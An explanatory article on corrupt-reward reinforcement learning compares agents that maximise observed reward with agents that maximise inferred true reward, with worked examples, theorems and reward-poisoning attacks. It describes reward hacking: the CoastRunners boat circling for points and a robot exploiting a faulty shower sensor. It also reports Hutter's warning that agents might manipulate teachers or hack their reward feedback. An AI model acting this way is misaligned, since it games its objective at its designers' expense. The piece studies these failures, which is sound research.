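# Bayesian agents that maximise expected true reward and agents that maximise expected observed reward

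## What the two agents are and how they are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do from a numerical reward that it tries to maximise. The designer tries to make the reward high when the agent does well. But the agent can also receive high reward for behaviour that nobody wanted if a sensor fails, the scoring program has a bug, or the designer rewards something that usually, but not always, accompanies the task.

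*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares two idealised agents in this situation. Both are Bayesian, meaning that they assign probabilities to the environments they might be in and revise those probabilities as they learn. The observed-reward agent (the paper's "RL agent") maximises the reward signal it expects to receive. The true-reward agent (the "CR agent") treats the signal as evidence about a true reward it cannot see, and maximises the expected value of that true reward. The paper proves that each agent can do almost as badly as any agent could, even though the true-reward agent looks much safer.

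### Decisions, policies and beliefs

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives each state a number. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A state is one arrangement of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds, and an action is a step in some direction. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "push the nearest diamond towards the goal".

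An agent seldom knows in advance which MDP it faces. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes the usual Bayesian approach, which is to fix a class of possible environments, give each an initial probability (the prior), and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as new experience comes in. The current probabilities are the agent's belief distribution. Suppose a slot machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. After one payout, the agent should give the 80% machine a probability of 80%, because that machine pays out four times as often as the other. After a second payout, the probability rises to about 94%. Evidence changes the agent's belief only if the candidate environments give that evidence different probabilities, so hearing a tune that both kinds of machine play would teach the agent nothing about the odds.

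An agent's beliefs also affect which actions are worth taking. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Bayes-adaptive MDP, a version of the model in which the agent considers how its beliefs will change when it decides what to do. Such an agent may pull a lever partly to learn from the result.

### The corrupt reward MDP

In an ordinary MDP the reward that the agent receives is correct by definition. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, has six parts:

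$$\mu = (S, A, V, T, \dot{R}, C)$$

Here $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ a finite set of actions, $V$ a finite set of possible reward values between 0 and 1, and $T$ the transition function. The true reward function $\dot{R}$ gives each state the reward it deserves. The corruption function $C$ takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

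A dot marks a true quantity, and a hat marks an observed one. In most states, $C_s$ may return the true reward unchanged, so the two rewards are equal. A state where they differ is called corrupt.

The agent never sees the true reward function $\dot{R}$, so its policy can depend only on the states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the rewards it has observed. The corruption function is fixed, so a corrupt state returns the same wrong reward on every visit, and repeat visits reveal nothing more about its true reward. Random noise is different because its errors average out, which is why most reinforcement learning methods can tolerate it.

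Everitt and colleagues apply the definition to badly specified rewards, sensory errors, an agent that hijacks its own reward channel and a program that misreads a human supervisor. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds side effects and the avoidance of supervision, and notes that a program which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour can infer a corrupt one if the expert acts suboptimally. Because the definition covers so many kinds of fault, a CRMDP records where the two rewards differ but not why, although an engineer would repair a broken sensor and a badly chosen reward in different ways.

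The best-known example, which involves no broken part, is described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that most people try to win by finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

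When the game is modelled as a CRMDP, its score is the observed reward. The true reward might be the boat's final position or the time it takes to finish, and the corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop. In the conference version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues set the true reward of the circling boat at a constant zero, since it makes no progress along the track. DeepMind (2020) blamed reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. The points for targets changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. On either account, the agent correctly learned to maximise the score, and more training on the same score would only have made it better at circling.

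### The two objectives

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of CRMDPs that the agent considers possible and $b(\mu)$ the probability that its belief distribution gives to the environment $\mu$. For a policy $\pi$ that runs from a fixed starting state until time $t$, write $\dot{G}(\pi, \mu)$ for the expected total of true reward in $\mu$, and $\hat{G}(\pi, \mu)$ for the expected total of observed reward. The true-reward agent follows the policy

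$$\pi^{\text{true}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \dot{G}(\pi, \mu)\, b(\mu)$$

and the observed-reward agent follows the policy

$$\pi^{\text{obs}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \hat{G}(\pi, \mu)\, b(\mu)$$

For each available policy, each agent calculates how much reward the policy would collect in every possible environment, weights each result by the environment's probability and adds them up. It then picks the policy with the largest sum. The sum needs no separate term for learning, because a policy can respond to whatever the agent observes along the way. Over a long run, good policies for either agent usually explore first and then use what the agent has learned.

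The formulas differ only in whether the reward is marked with a dot, for true reward, or a hat, for observed reward. Both agents have the same class of environments and the same prior, so if they go through the same experiences they reach the same beliefs, including about which states are corrupt. The observed-reward agent may be practically certain that a state's reward is false and go there anyway, because its objective has no term for whether the signal is true.

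Some invented numbers for the boat show the arithmetic. Suppose that racing pays 0.5 per step in both true and observed reward, and that circling in the lagoon shows 0.6. In one possible environment the lagoon points are genuine. In the other, circling deserves 0. If the belief distribution gives each environment a probability of one half, the agents compare the following values:

| Policy | Expected observed reward per step | Expected true reward per step |
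|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The observed-reward agent circles in the lagoon, while the true-reward agent races. But if the belief distribution had given 90% to the environment with genuine lagoon points, the expected true reward from circling would have been 0.54, and both agents would have circled. Experience in the lagoon could not correct that belief, because the signal there is 0.6 in either environment and Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. The true-reward agent's performance can therefore depend heavily on its prior.

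The two agents prefer the same policies if the belief distribution rules out corruption, because observed and true reward are then equal in every state of every environment under consideration. Everitt and colleagues require $b$ to give nonzero probability to every member of $\mathcal{M}$, so the designer has to rule out corruption through the choice of class, either by declaring every state safe or by setting the permitted number of corrupt states to zero. The agents can also agree when corruption is present but harmless. If observed reward were exactly half of true reward everywhere, it would be wrong in every state with a true reward above zero but would still rank all policies correctly.

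### Regret

To compare agents, Everitt and colleagues use regret, the true reward that an agent loses relative to the best policy for the environment it is actually in:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \dot{G}(\pi', \mu) - \dot{G}(\pi, \mu)$$

The comparison policy $\pi'$ may depend on $\mu$, so it can be chosen with knowledge of the environment. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss over all environments in $\mathcal{M}$. In the boat example, circling for ever has a worst-case regret of 0.5 per step, which occurs if the lagoon points are worthless. Racing for ever has a worst-case regret of 0.1 per step, which occurs if they are genuine. Some loss during early exploration is unavoidable, so the paper's main results concern regret divided by $t$ as $t$ grows without limit. This limit removes the effect of a one-off loss from learning but keeps the effect of a permanent mistake.

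Both agents are judged by true reward, even though only one of them tries to maximise it, because judging them by observed reward would favour the behaviour the model is meant to detect. Under observed reward, the circling boat would have no regret in either environment, and the racing boat would lose 0.1 per step in both.

The choice of the worst case over an average needs more defence, since it ignores how improbable the worst environment may be. But if the average were weighted by the agent's own beliefs, no other agent could beat the true-reward agent, because it maximises exactly that average. An agent with the highest average can also still fail in particular environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments. No agent has a higher average under AIXI's prior, but AIXI does not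 achieve the highest reward in every individual environment.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes two environments, each with two possible first actions. In one environment, the first action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the second leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent tries first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments. No reward in this example is false, so high worst-case regret alone does not show that corruption caused it. Everitt and colleagues therefore exclude such traps before they prove that both of their agents can fail.

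### True reward and the intended objective

An agent with no regret might still disappoint its designer, because somebody has to translate the intended objective (what the designer wants done) into the function $\dot{R}$, and the translation may be wrong. The true reward is whatever $\dot{R}$ assigns, and $\dot{R}$ is correct by assumption in the model.

In the boat race, final position and finishing time are both reasonable choices for the true reward, but they can favour different driving. A boat that rams its rivals may improve its position while losing time. Neither choice gives any weight to the fires and collisions, which a designer might well care about. If $\dot{R}$ omits them, a true-reward agent with perfect knowledge of $\dot{R}$ will ignore them too and still score perfectly on the formal measure.

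The difficulty predates the CRMDP. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that the MDP framework assumes a designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task, and they question that assumption. They distinguish "intended rewards", which encourage the intended task, from the rewards the agent receives. The 2017 model similarly distinguishes the true reward $\dot{R}$ from the observed reward $\hat{R}$. It describes precisely how an agent might fail to optimise $\dot{R}$, but the mathematics cannot establish whether $\dot{R}$ was the right function to optimise.

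### Where the agents come from, and what approximates them

The observed-reward agent derives from Hutter's work on general agents. In his 2003 model, each input has two parts, an ordinary observation and a reward, and "the goal of the agent should be to maximize received rewards". His AIXI agent considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Hutter expected humans to supply the rewards so they could dictate what counts as good.

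Hutter also warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. But where false reward carries no later penalty, as in the boat's lagoon, the agent's objective gives it no reason to resist.

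In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that agents designed to maximise expected reward would often pursue goals that conflict with human goals. He proposed instead "value learners", which learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (a function that scores outcomes by how desirable they are). The designer must give such an agent an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. The true-reward agent is a value learner whose evidence is the observed reward, and it interprets that evidence using its prior over reward and corruption functions. Everitt, Krakovna, Hutter and colleagues put the two designs into one model with the same beliefs, so that they can be compared directly.

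Both agents require exact calculations that are infeasible in most practical settings. Everitt and colleagues present them as idealisations of methods that people do use. Tabular Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and adjusts them after every reward, converges to the behaviour of the observed-reward agent, at least in simple settings. It has no belief distribution, so it reaches the same policy by a different method. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward function from the actions of a human who knows it, can be seen as an attempt to build the true-reward agent.

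## A robot whose shower reads as maximum reward

Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that discovers it observes the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because its reward sensor short-circuits or a buffer overflows. In a CRMDP, the shower's corruption function turns every true reward into 1. The original example gives no probabilities, but adding a few invented ones shows how each agent responds to a suspiciously good reading and how much the true-reward agent's response depends on its prior.

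### One reading in the shower

Suppose the house has two rooms, a kitchen and a shower, and at each step the robot can stay where it is or move to the other room. The designer has tested the kitchen, so the robot knows that the 0.8 it observes there is the true reward. Rewards can take six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the shower is not corrupt, its true reward is equally likely to be any of the six, and the robot observes that value. If the shower is corrupt, the robot always observes 1 there, and the true reward is 0.

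The belief distribution therefore covers seven possible houses, six with an honest shower and one with a corrupt shower. Let $c$ be the prior probability of the corrupt one. Each of the others has a prior probability of $(1-c)/6$. When the robot enters the shower and observes 1, it can rule out five of the honest houses. The two that remain are the house where the shower deserves 1 and the house where it is corrupt and deserves 0. Bayes' rule gives

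$$P(\text{corrupt} \mid \text{reading of } 1) = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)/6} = \frac{6c}{1+5c}$$

With a 10% prior on corruption, the corrupt house has a weight of 0.10 and the remaining uncorrupted house a weight of 0.15, so the posterior probability of corruption is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. The shower then has an expected true reward of 0.6. The true-reward agent stays in the kitchen, where the reward is 0.8. The observed-reward agent moves to the shower, because it will observe a reward of 1 there in either house.

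With a 2% prior, the posterior is only about 11%. The shower has an expected true reward of about 0.89, and both agents go there.

| Prior probability of corruption | Probability after a reading of 1 | Expected true reward in the shower | True-reward agent | Observed-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9% | 0.89 | Shower | Shower |
| 4% | 20% | 0.80 | Indifferent | Shower |
| 10% | 40% | 0.60 | Kitchen | Shower |

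The true-reward agent switches from the shower to the kitchen when its prior probability that the shower is corrupt reaches 4%. At that point the posterior is 20% and the two rooms have equal expected true reward. An agent with a 2% prior stays in the shower and, if the shower is corrupt, loses 0.8 per step. This is the same loss as the observed-reward agent's, even though the true-reward agent has reasoned correctly.

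The 4% figure also depends on the number of possible reward values. A reading of 1 is six times as likely from a corrupt shower as from an honest one because there are six equally likely honest values. With $n$ such values, the switch happens at a prior of $1/(4n+1)$. If the scale ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the true-reward agent would distrust the shower at any prior above about 2.2%. In steps of 0.01, the limit would be about 0.25%. The assumption that all honest values are equally likely is therefore not neutral, since it makes the agent more suspicious when the reward scale has finer steps.

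### Visits before and after the first reading

The prior also determines whether the robot should enter the shower. At a prior of 10%, the true-reward agent has no reason to. A reading of 1 would leave the shower worth 0.6, less than the kitchen's 0.8. A reading of 0.8 would make the two equal, and any lower reading would make the shower worse. Since no reading would make the agent prefer the shower, a visit has no value as an experiment. The agent therefore stays in the kitchen even in the house where the shower's true reward is 1, and never learns that it is losing 0.2 per step there.

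The observed-reward agent has more to gain. At the same prior, it expects to observe 0.55 on a first visit to the shower, which is 0.25 less than in the kitchen. But it has a 25% chance of observing 1, in which case it can collect an extra 0.2 of observed reward on every later step. The visit therefore increases its expected total observed reward if more than five steps remain afterwards.

Once the robot has observed 1, it learns nothing from further visits, because both remaining houses produce the same reading every time. With a 10% prior, the probability of corruption is 40% after the first visit and stays there. The robot also learns nothing in the kitchen, because the kitchen is identical in both houses. A report on the shower from a person in another room could help.

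If the robot's first reading had been 0.6, it could have concluded at once that the shower was not corrupt, because a corrupt shower always reads 1 in this example. The robot could draw that conclusion from a single reading only because the example allows so few kinds of fault.

### When any corruption is possible

At the opposite extreme, any state may turn any true reward into any observed reward. The kitchen is then as doubtful as the shower, and a reading of 0.6 proves nothing. Everitt and colleagues prove what they call a No Free Lunch theorem for this case, after earlier theorems of that name about optimisation. Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy $\pi$, every starting state and every length of time,

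$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \text{Regret}(\pi, \mu) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi'} \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \text{Regret}(\pi', \mu)$$

By the theorem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, even if the policy randomises or has unlimited computing power.

The proof gives every environment a partner in which the true rewards are upside down. Take an environment $\mu$ with true reward function $\dot{R}$ and corruption function $C$. Its partner $\mu^-$ has the same states, actions and transitions, but

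$$\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$$

A room that deserves 0.8 in $\mu$ deserves 0.2 in $\mu^-$. The partner's corruption function undoes the flip and then applies the original corruption, so the robot observes the same reward in both environments:

$$C^-_s(\dot{R}^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot{R}(s))) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

The partner belongs to $\mathcal{M}$ because $\mathcal{M}$ contains all functions of both kinds. The even spacing guarantees that $1 - r$ is a possible reward whenever $r$ is.

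A policy can respond only to states, actions and observed rewards. These have the same probabilities in $\mu$ and $\mu^-$, so the policy visits each state equally often, on average, in both. At every step the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. Over $t$ steps, therefore,

$$\dot{G}(\pi, \mu) + \dot{G}(\pi, \mu^-) = t$$

Now let $M$ be the highest expected total of true reward that any policy can collect in $\mu$, and $m$ the lowest. The policy that collects least in $\mu$ collects most in $\mu^-$, where its total is $t - m$. The regret of $\pi$ in $\mu$ is $M - \dot{G}(\pi, \mu)$. Its regret in $\mu^-$ is

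$$(t - m) - (t - \dot{G}(\pi, \mu)) = \dot{G}(\pi, \mu) - m$$

These two regrets add up to $M - m$ for every policy $\pi$, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. To finish the proof, we choose $\mu$ to be the environment with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$. That gap is the largest regret any policy can have in any environment in $\mathcal{M}$, and every policy has at least half that regret in $\mu$ or in $\mu^-$.

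The two-room house makes a small illustration. Suppose the robot still observes 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, but either reading may be false. In one possible environment the shower deserves 1 and the kitchen 0. In its partner the shower deserves 0 and the kitchen 1. Over a long run, three policies have the following regret per step:

| Policy | Regret if only the shower is good | Regret if only the kitchen is good | Larger of the two |
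|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spend half the time in each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues make the same point with a robot that can stand in the shower or bake cakes. It does badly in the shower if the shower reward is false, and it does badly baking cakes if the cake reward is false and the shower reward is correct. The robot can't protect itself by being cautious, because it has no way to tell which behaviour is the cautious one.

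### What the factor of one half means

The factor compares worst cases, and the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every house. The factor does not mean that a robot loses half its reward, or that it will do badly in the house it is actually in. If every sensor in the house works, a robot that learns to maximise observed reward has no regret except from early exploration.

In the table above, the policy that reaches one half does so by ignoring the rewards and dividing its time equally. In a larger house no policy can do even that well, so the factor does not mean that a clever policy can halve its losses. If there are ten rooms and the robot can move between any two of them in one step, then for any set of readings there is some room where it spends at most a tenth of its time. The class contains an environment with exactly those readings in which that room deserves 1 and all the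 others deserve 0. The robot's regret there is at least 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. The bound of one half therefore understates the worst-case regret in larger houses, and with many freely reachable rooms even the best policy is nearly as bad as the worst.

More time does not help either, since the theorem holds for every $t$. A robot in the wrong half of a flipped pair never observes any evidence that it is there, whereas an agent that chose wrongly in Hutter's heaven and hell example could see from its later rewards that it was in hell.

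Suppose the Bayesian agents' belief distribution gives each environment and its flipped partner the same probability. Every policy's true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$, so every policy has the same expected true reward, $t/2$. The true-reward agent is then indifferent between the shower, the kitchen and any other behaviour. No experience can change this, because the two environments in each pair always remain equally likely. The observed-reward agent still clearly prefers the shower. The true-reward agent can prefer one room to another only if its prior favours one member of a pair over the other, such as a prior on which sensors usually work.

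The same difficulty arises for an agent that learns by imitation and receives no rewards. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a one-state example in which an expert's recorded actions contain an unknown amount of noise. Suppose the record shows the expert cooking 70% of the time and showering 30%. This same record could result if the expert always cooks and noise has replaced 30% of the record, or if there is no noise and the expert showers 30% of the time. If cooking is much more valuable than showering, a learner cannot be sure of performing well without a further assumption about the noise or a different kind of feedback.

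### Assumptions that break the symmetry

Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if the class contains every corruption function, observed and true reward are effectively unconnected and an agent has nothing to learn from. They take the theorem as a reason to state exactly how the two are supposed to be connected.

Everitt and colleagues limit how many states may be corrupt, but not the size of each error. If the observed reward were never off by more than some small amount $\varepsilon$, a policy that looks good would be nearly as good as it looks, but the cases that prompted the theory break this assumption. The shower's observed reward is 1 while its true reward may be 0, and the boat gets a high score in the lagoon without making progress along the track.

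*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* compares neighbouring states. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of any two states may differ by no more than the distance between them. If the kitchen's observed reward of 0.8 is correct and the shower is 0.1 away, the shower's true reward must be between 0.7 and 0.9, so its observed reward of 1 is false.

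This smoothness does not rule out the flip by itself, because inverting every reward leaves the size of the differences between them unchanged. The paper therefore adds the condition that corrupt states clash with their neighbours more than uncorrupted ones do. If every reading in a house is accurate and the rewards are smooth, nearly every reading in its flipped partner is false, yet none of them clash, so the added condition excludes the partner from the class. Under these assumptions, a simple procedure finds every corrupt state. It ranks the states by how badly they clash and marks them as corrupt, from the worst down, until the remaining states no longer clash.

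To set the distance at 0.1, the designer must already know that the shower cannot be much better than the kitchen, which is most of what the robot was trying to find out.

### Faults that come and go

The shower's fault is hard to detect because it occurs on every visit. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study faults that occur at random. At each step, with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the agent observes a reward drawn from the true distribution for its current state and action. With probability $\varepsilon$, which must be less than one half, an adversary sets the reward. The adversary can choose any number and can base it on the state and the history, but it cannot choose which steps are corrupted.

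If the true rewards contain no noise, the agent can recover them exactly. Suppose the shower's true reward is 0 and the short circuit happens on a random 10% of visits. After a hundred visits, the robot will have observed about ninety zeros and ten false readings. The median is 0, however large the false readings are. More visits now help, because they reduce the chance that most readings are false.

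The two agents can still choose differently here. If each false reading is 100, the average observed reward in the shower is 10. The observed-reward agent should go there, because false readings count towards the reward it maximises. An agent that takes the median as its estimate of true reward would stay in the kitchen.

The problem is harder when true rewards vary from visit to visit, because a rare true reward can look like a false one. Maity and Mitra adapt Q-learning to this case. For each state and action, their algorithm keeps every observed reward and splits them into two halves. It uses one half to set limits beyond which values count as extreme, then averages the values in the other half that fall within those limits. It also discards this average if it lies outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. The method needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ in advance.

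Their guarantee concerns the error in the agent's estimate of how much reward each action will eventually lead to. After $T$ observations, one part of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as in ordinary Q-learning. The other part is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and never disappears, and a hundredfold cut in the rate of corruption reduces it only tenfold. It does not depend on how large the false rewards are, but it grows if the agent rarely takes some action in some state. In simulations on small standard environments, including one called Taxi, ordinary Q-learning made significant errors, while the new versions came close to the correct values.

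Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can remove the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term, and the proof again uses two environments that look identical. Each has one state and one action. With $\varepsilon$ at 4% and a noise level of 1, the numbers are as follows:

- In environment A, the true reward is 5 about 1% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of about 0.05. The adversary supplies −5 on half of its turns, and 0 or 5 on a quarter each.
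- Environment B is the mirror image. The true reward is −5 about 1% of the time, for an average of about −0.05, and the adversary supplies 5 on half of its turns.

In both environments the agent observes 5 on 2% of steps, −5 on 2% and 0 on the rest. It cannot tell which environment it is in, however long it watches, so it must misjudge the average reward by at least 0.05 in one of them. The argument has the same form as the No Free Lunch proof, but the error is far smaller. In the two-room house, a room's reward was 0 in one of the indistinguishable environments and 1 in the other. Here the average rewards differ by about 0.1, and the difference shrinks towards 0 as $\varepsilon$ does.

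### Poisoned rewards

A low overall rate of false rewards protects the agent only if the false rewards are spread out. An attacker who can choose which rewards to alter can mislead the agent with far fewer of them. Suppose, with new numbers, that the true reward is 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.4 in the shower, and that the robot chooses one room per day. To steer it to the shower, the attacker changes the reward to 0 whenever the robot chooses the kitchen and leaves the shower's reward alone. The robot soon learns to prefer the shower and tries the kitchen less and less often. Nearly every reward it then observes is true, but it permanently gets 0.4 less reward per day than it would in the kitchen.

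Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, ask which environments permit such an attack. They call an environment attackable if the attacker can make any competent learner follow a chosen target policy in almost all episodes, while the total amount by which it alters the rewards becomes negligible relative to the number of episodes. A learner is competent if its average regret would tend to zero under unaltered rewards.

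Their answer applies to linear MDPs. In these, each state and action has a list of known numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights that the learner must discover. Transition probabilities are linear in the features too. The attacker looks for a false set of weights that meets these conditions:

- At every state that the target policy visits, the target action looks better than every other action by at least some margin.
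- The reward for the target action is unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner does what the attacker wants.
- The false weights are no larger than the model permits.

Finding the largest margin is a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The paper proves that the environment is attackable if and only if this margin is positive. When it is, the attacker needs to tamper only when the learner deviates from the target policy, which a competent learner does less and less often. If the margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learner, with no special defences, will resist every attack that involves little total tampering. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such environments intrinsically robust.

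In the house, the margin can be positive or negative, depending on whether the rooms share a feature. If each room has its own weight, the attacker can lower the kitchen's reward without changing the shower's, and the margin is positive. Suppose instead that both rooms share a single feature, such as the amount of housework within reach, which is 1 in the kitchen and 0.5 in the shower, and that its true weight is 0.8. Each unaltered reward of 0.4 in the shower is then evidence that the weight is 0.8, and therefore that the kitchen's reward is 0.8. The attacker cannot make the shower look better than the kitchen without changing the shower's reward, and the best margin it can achieve is −0.4. To keep the robot in the shower, it would also have to keep falsifying the rewards there every day.

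To test the theory, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used three simulated control tasks, in which a legged robot runs, a car climbs a hill and a pendulum balances upright. The attacker tried to make the robot run backwards, the car climb the opposite hill and the pendulum stay at 90 degrees. Since these tasks are not linear, the researchers trained a program to find features that made them approximately linear. They collected 100 learned versions that the theory predicted were vulnerable and 100 that it predicted were robust, and ran up to 20,000 episodes in each. Depending on the task, the attacker achieved its target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the cases where the theory predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of those where it predicted failure. The same task could be classed as vulnerable or robust depending on how the training had gone, so the classification applies to the learned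 version, and the researchers warn that it may not hold for the original task.

Even if the robot were correctly judged robust, it would still be vulnerable to its faulty shower. Robustness means only that, to succeed, an attack must alter the rewards by a total that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A short circuit that turns 0 into 1 on every visit does exactly that, and nothing limits the total it can alter.

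## Six states, two of which may report false rewards

The No Free Lunch theorem covers a robot whose sensors may be wrong everywhere and in any way. Designers usually know more than that, so Everitt and colleagues add two assumptions. One limits how many states may be corrupt, and the other makes the environment easy to act in. They prove that both Bayesian agents can still lose nearly all the reward available, and an example with six states shows why.

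### The two assumptions

Under the limited-corruption assumption, some states are safe and the rest are risky. The designer has made sure that the safe states report their true rewards. For a robot, these might be the states in which it is back in the laboratory. At most $q$ of the risky states are corrupt. The agent knows $q$ and which states are safe, but not which risky states are corrupt.

Limiting corruption to two states should help because it breaks the symmetry behind the No Free Lunch theorem. If the readings from all six risky states are true, then in the environment's flipped partner every reading is false unless it equals one half. The limit usually excludes that partner and guarantees that at least four of the six readings are true, so the readings carry information.

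The easy-environment assumption has three parts:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.
- In every state, the agent has an action that keeps it there.
- High rewards are common. For every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$.

The first part excludes traps such as Hutter's hell, and the second lets an agent that has found a good state stay in it forever. The third part requires at least half of the risky states to have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and at least a third to have a true reward of 2/3 or more. This excludes what Everitt and colleagues call needle-in-a-haystack problems, where every state has an observed reward of 0 and only one, which is corrupt, has a higher true reward. An agent could find that state only by luck, so failing to find it would reveal little about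 how the agent handles false rewards.

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent can stay in any state it chooses, though they concede that this is seldom true outside toy problems. They make the assumption partly because it strengthens a negative result. If an agent fails even under this assumption, the failure can't be attributed to a difficult environment.

### Six readings

The states are numbered 1 to 6, and each action takes the agent straight to one of them, possibly the one it is already in. All six states are risky, at most two are corrupt, and every reward is a multiple of 1/6. The agent visits each state and observes a reward of 1/6 in state 1, 2/6 in state 2, and so on up to 1 in state 6.

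These readings fit an environment in which all six states report their true rewards. They also fit one in which the true rewards of states 1 and 6 are swapped, so that the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 1/6 in state 6. The swapped environment meets both assumptions, because only two of its states are corrupt and its true rewards are the same six numbers in a different order.

The observed-reward agent settles in state 6, which has the highest reading. The true-reward agent must first work out how likely that reading is to be false. With six states, high rewards are common enough only if the lowest true reward is at least 1/6, the second lowest at least 2/6, and so on. At least one state must therefore have a true reward of 1. There are 171 assignments of true rewards that satisfy this rule and disagree with at most two readings. One has no false readings, 15 have one and 155 have two.

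As an invented example, suppose the agent gives the 171 possibilities equal probability. It is then 91% sure that two of the readings are false, but also 91% sure that state 6's reading is true. State 6's reading is false in only 15 of the 171 possibilities, because they must meet strict conditions. If state 6's true reward were less than 1, some other state's would have to be 1, so those two states would have to be the two corrupt ones. Some combinations of true rewards are also ruled out. For example, state 6's could not be 1/6 while state 2's was 1, because states 1 and 6 would then both have a true reward of 1/6, and only one state may.

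| State | Observed reward | True reward if all are honest | True reward if 1 and 6 are swapped | Expected true reward over the 171 possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.97 |

The true-reward agent therefore also settles in state 6. In the honest environment, both agents earn 1 per step, and their only regret comes from exploring. In the swapped environment, they earn 1/6 per step when they could have earned 1 in the state with the lowest observed reward, so their regret is 5/6 per step.

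### The theorem and its proof

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version. For any number $n$ of risky states, and any limit $q$ from 2 to $n$, there is a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that satisfies both assumptions and in which

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \text{Regret}(\pi^{\text{obs}}, \mu) \;=\; \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \text{Regret}(\pi^{\text{true}}, \mu) \;=\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

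Rewards in this class run from $1/n$ to 1, so no agent could have a higher regret per step than $1 - 1/n$, which is 5/6 with six states and 0.99 with a hundred. Two corrupt states are enough to cause this regret at any size, so adding honest states makes the worst case worse. By contrast, the error that Maity and Mitra could not remove shrank as false rewards became rarer. Their false rewards came at random moments, whereas here only two of a hundred states may be corrupt, but the agent spends all its time in one of those two.

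The proof extends the six-state example. Every action takes the agent directly to a chosen state. Any safe states have a true reward of $1/n$, so the agent gains little by choosing them. Some risky state always has an observed reward of $1/n$, and the observed rewards themselves satisfy the rule that high rewards are common.

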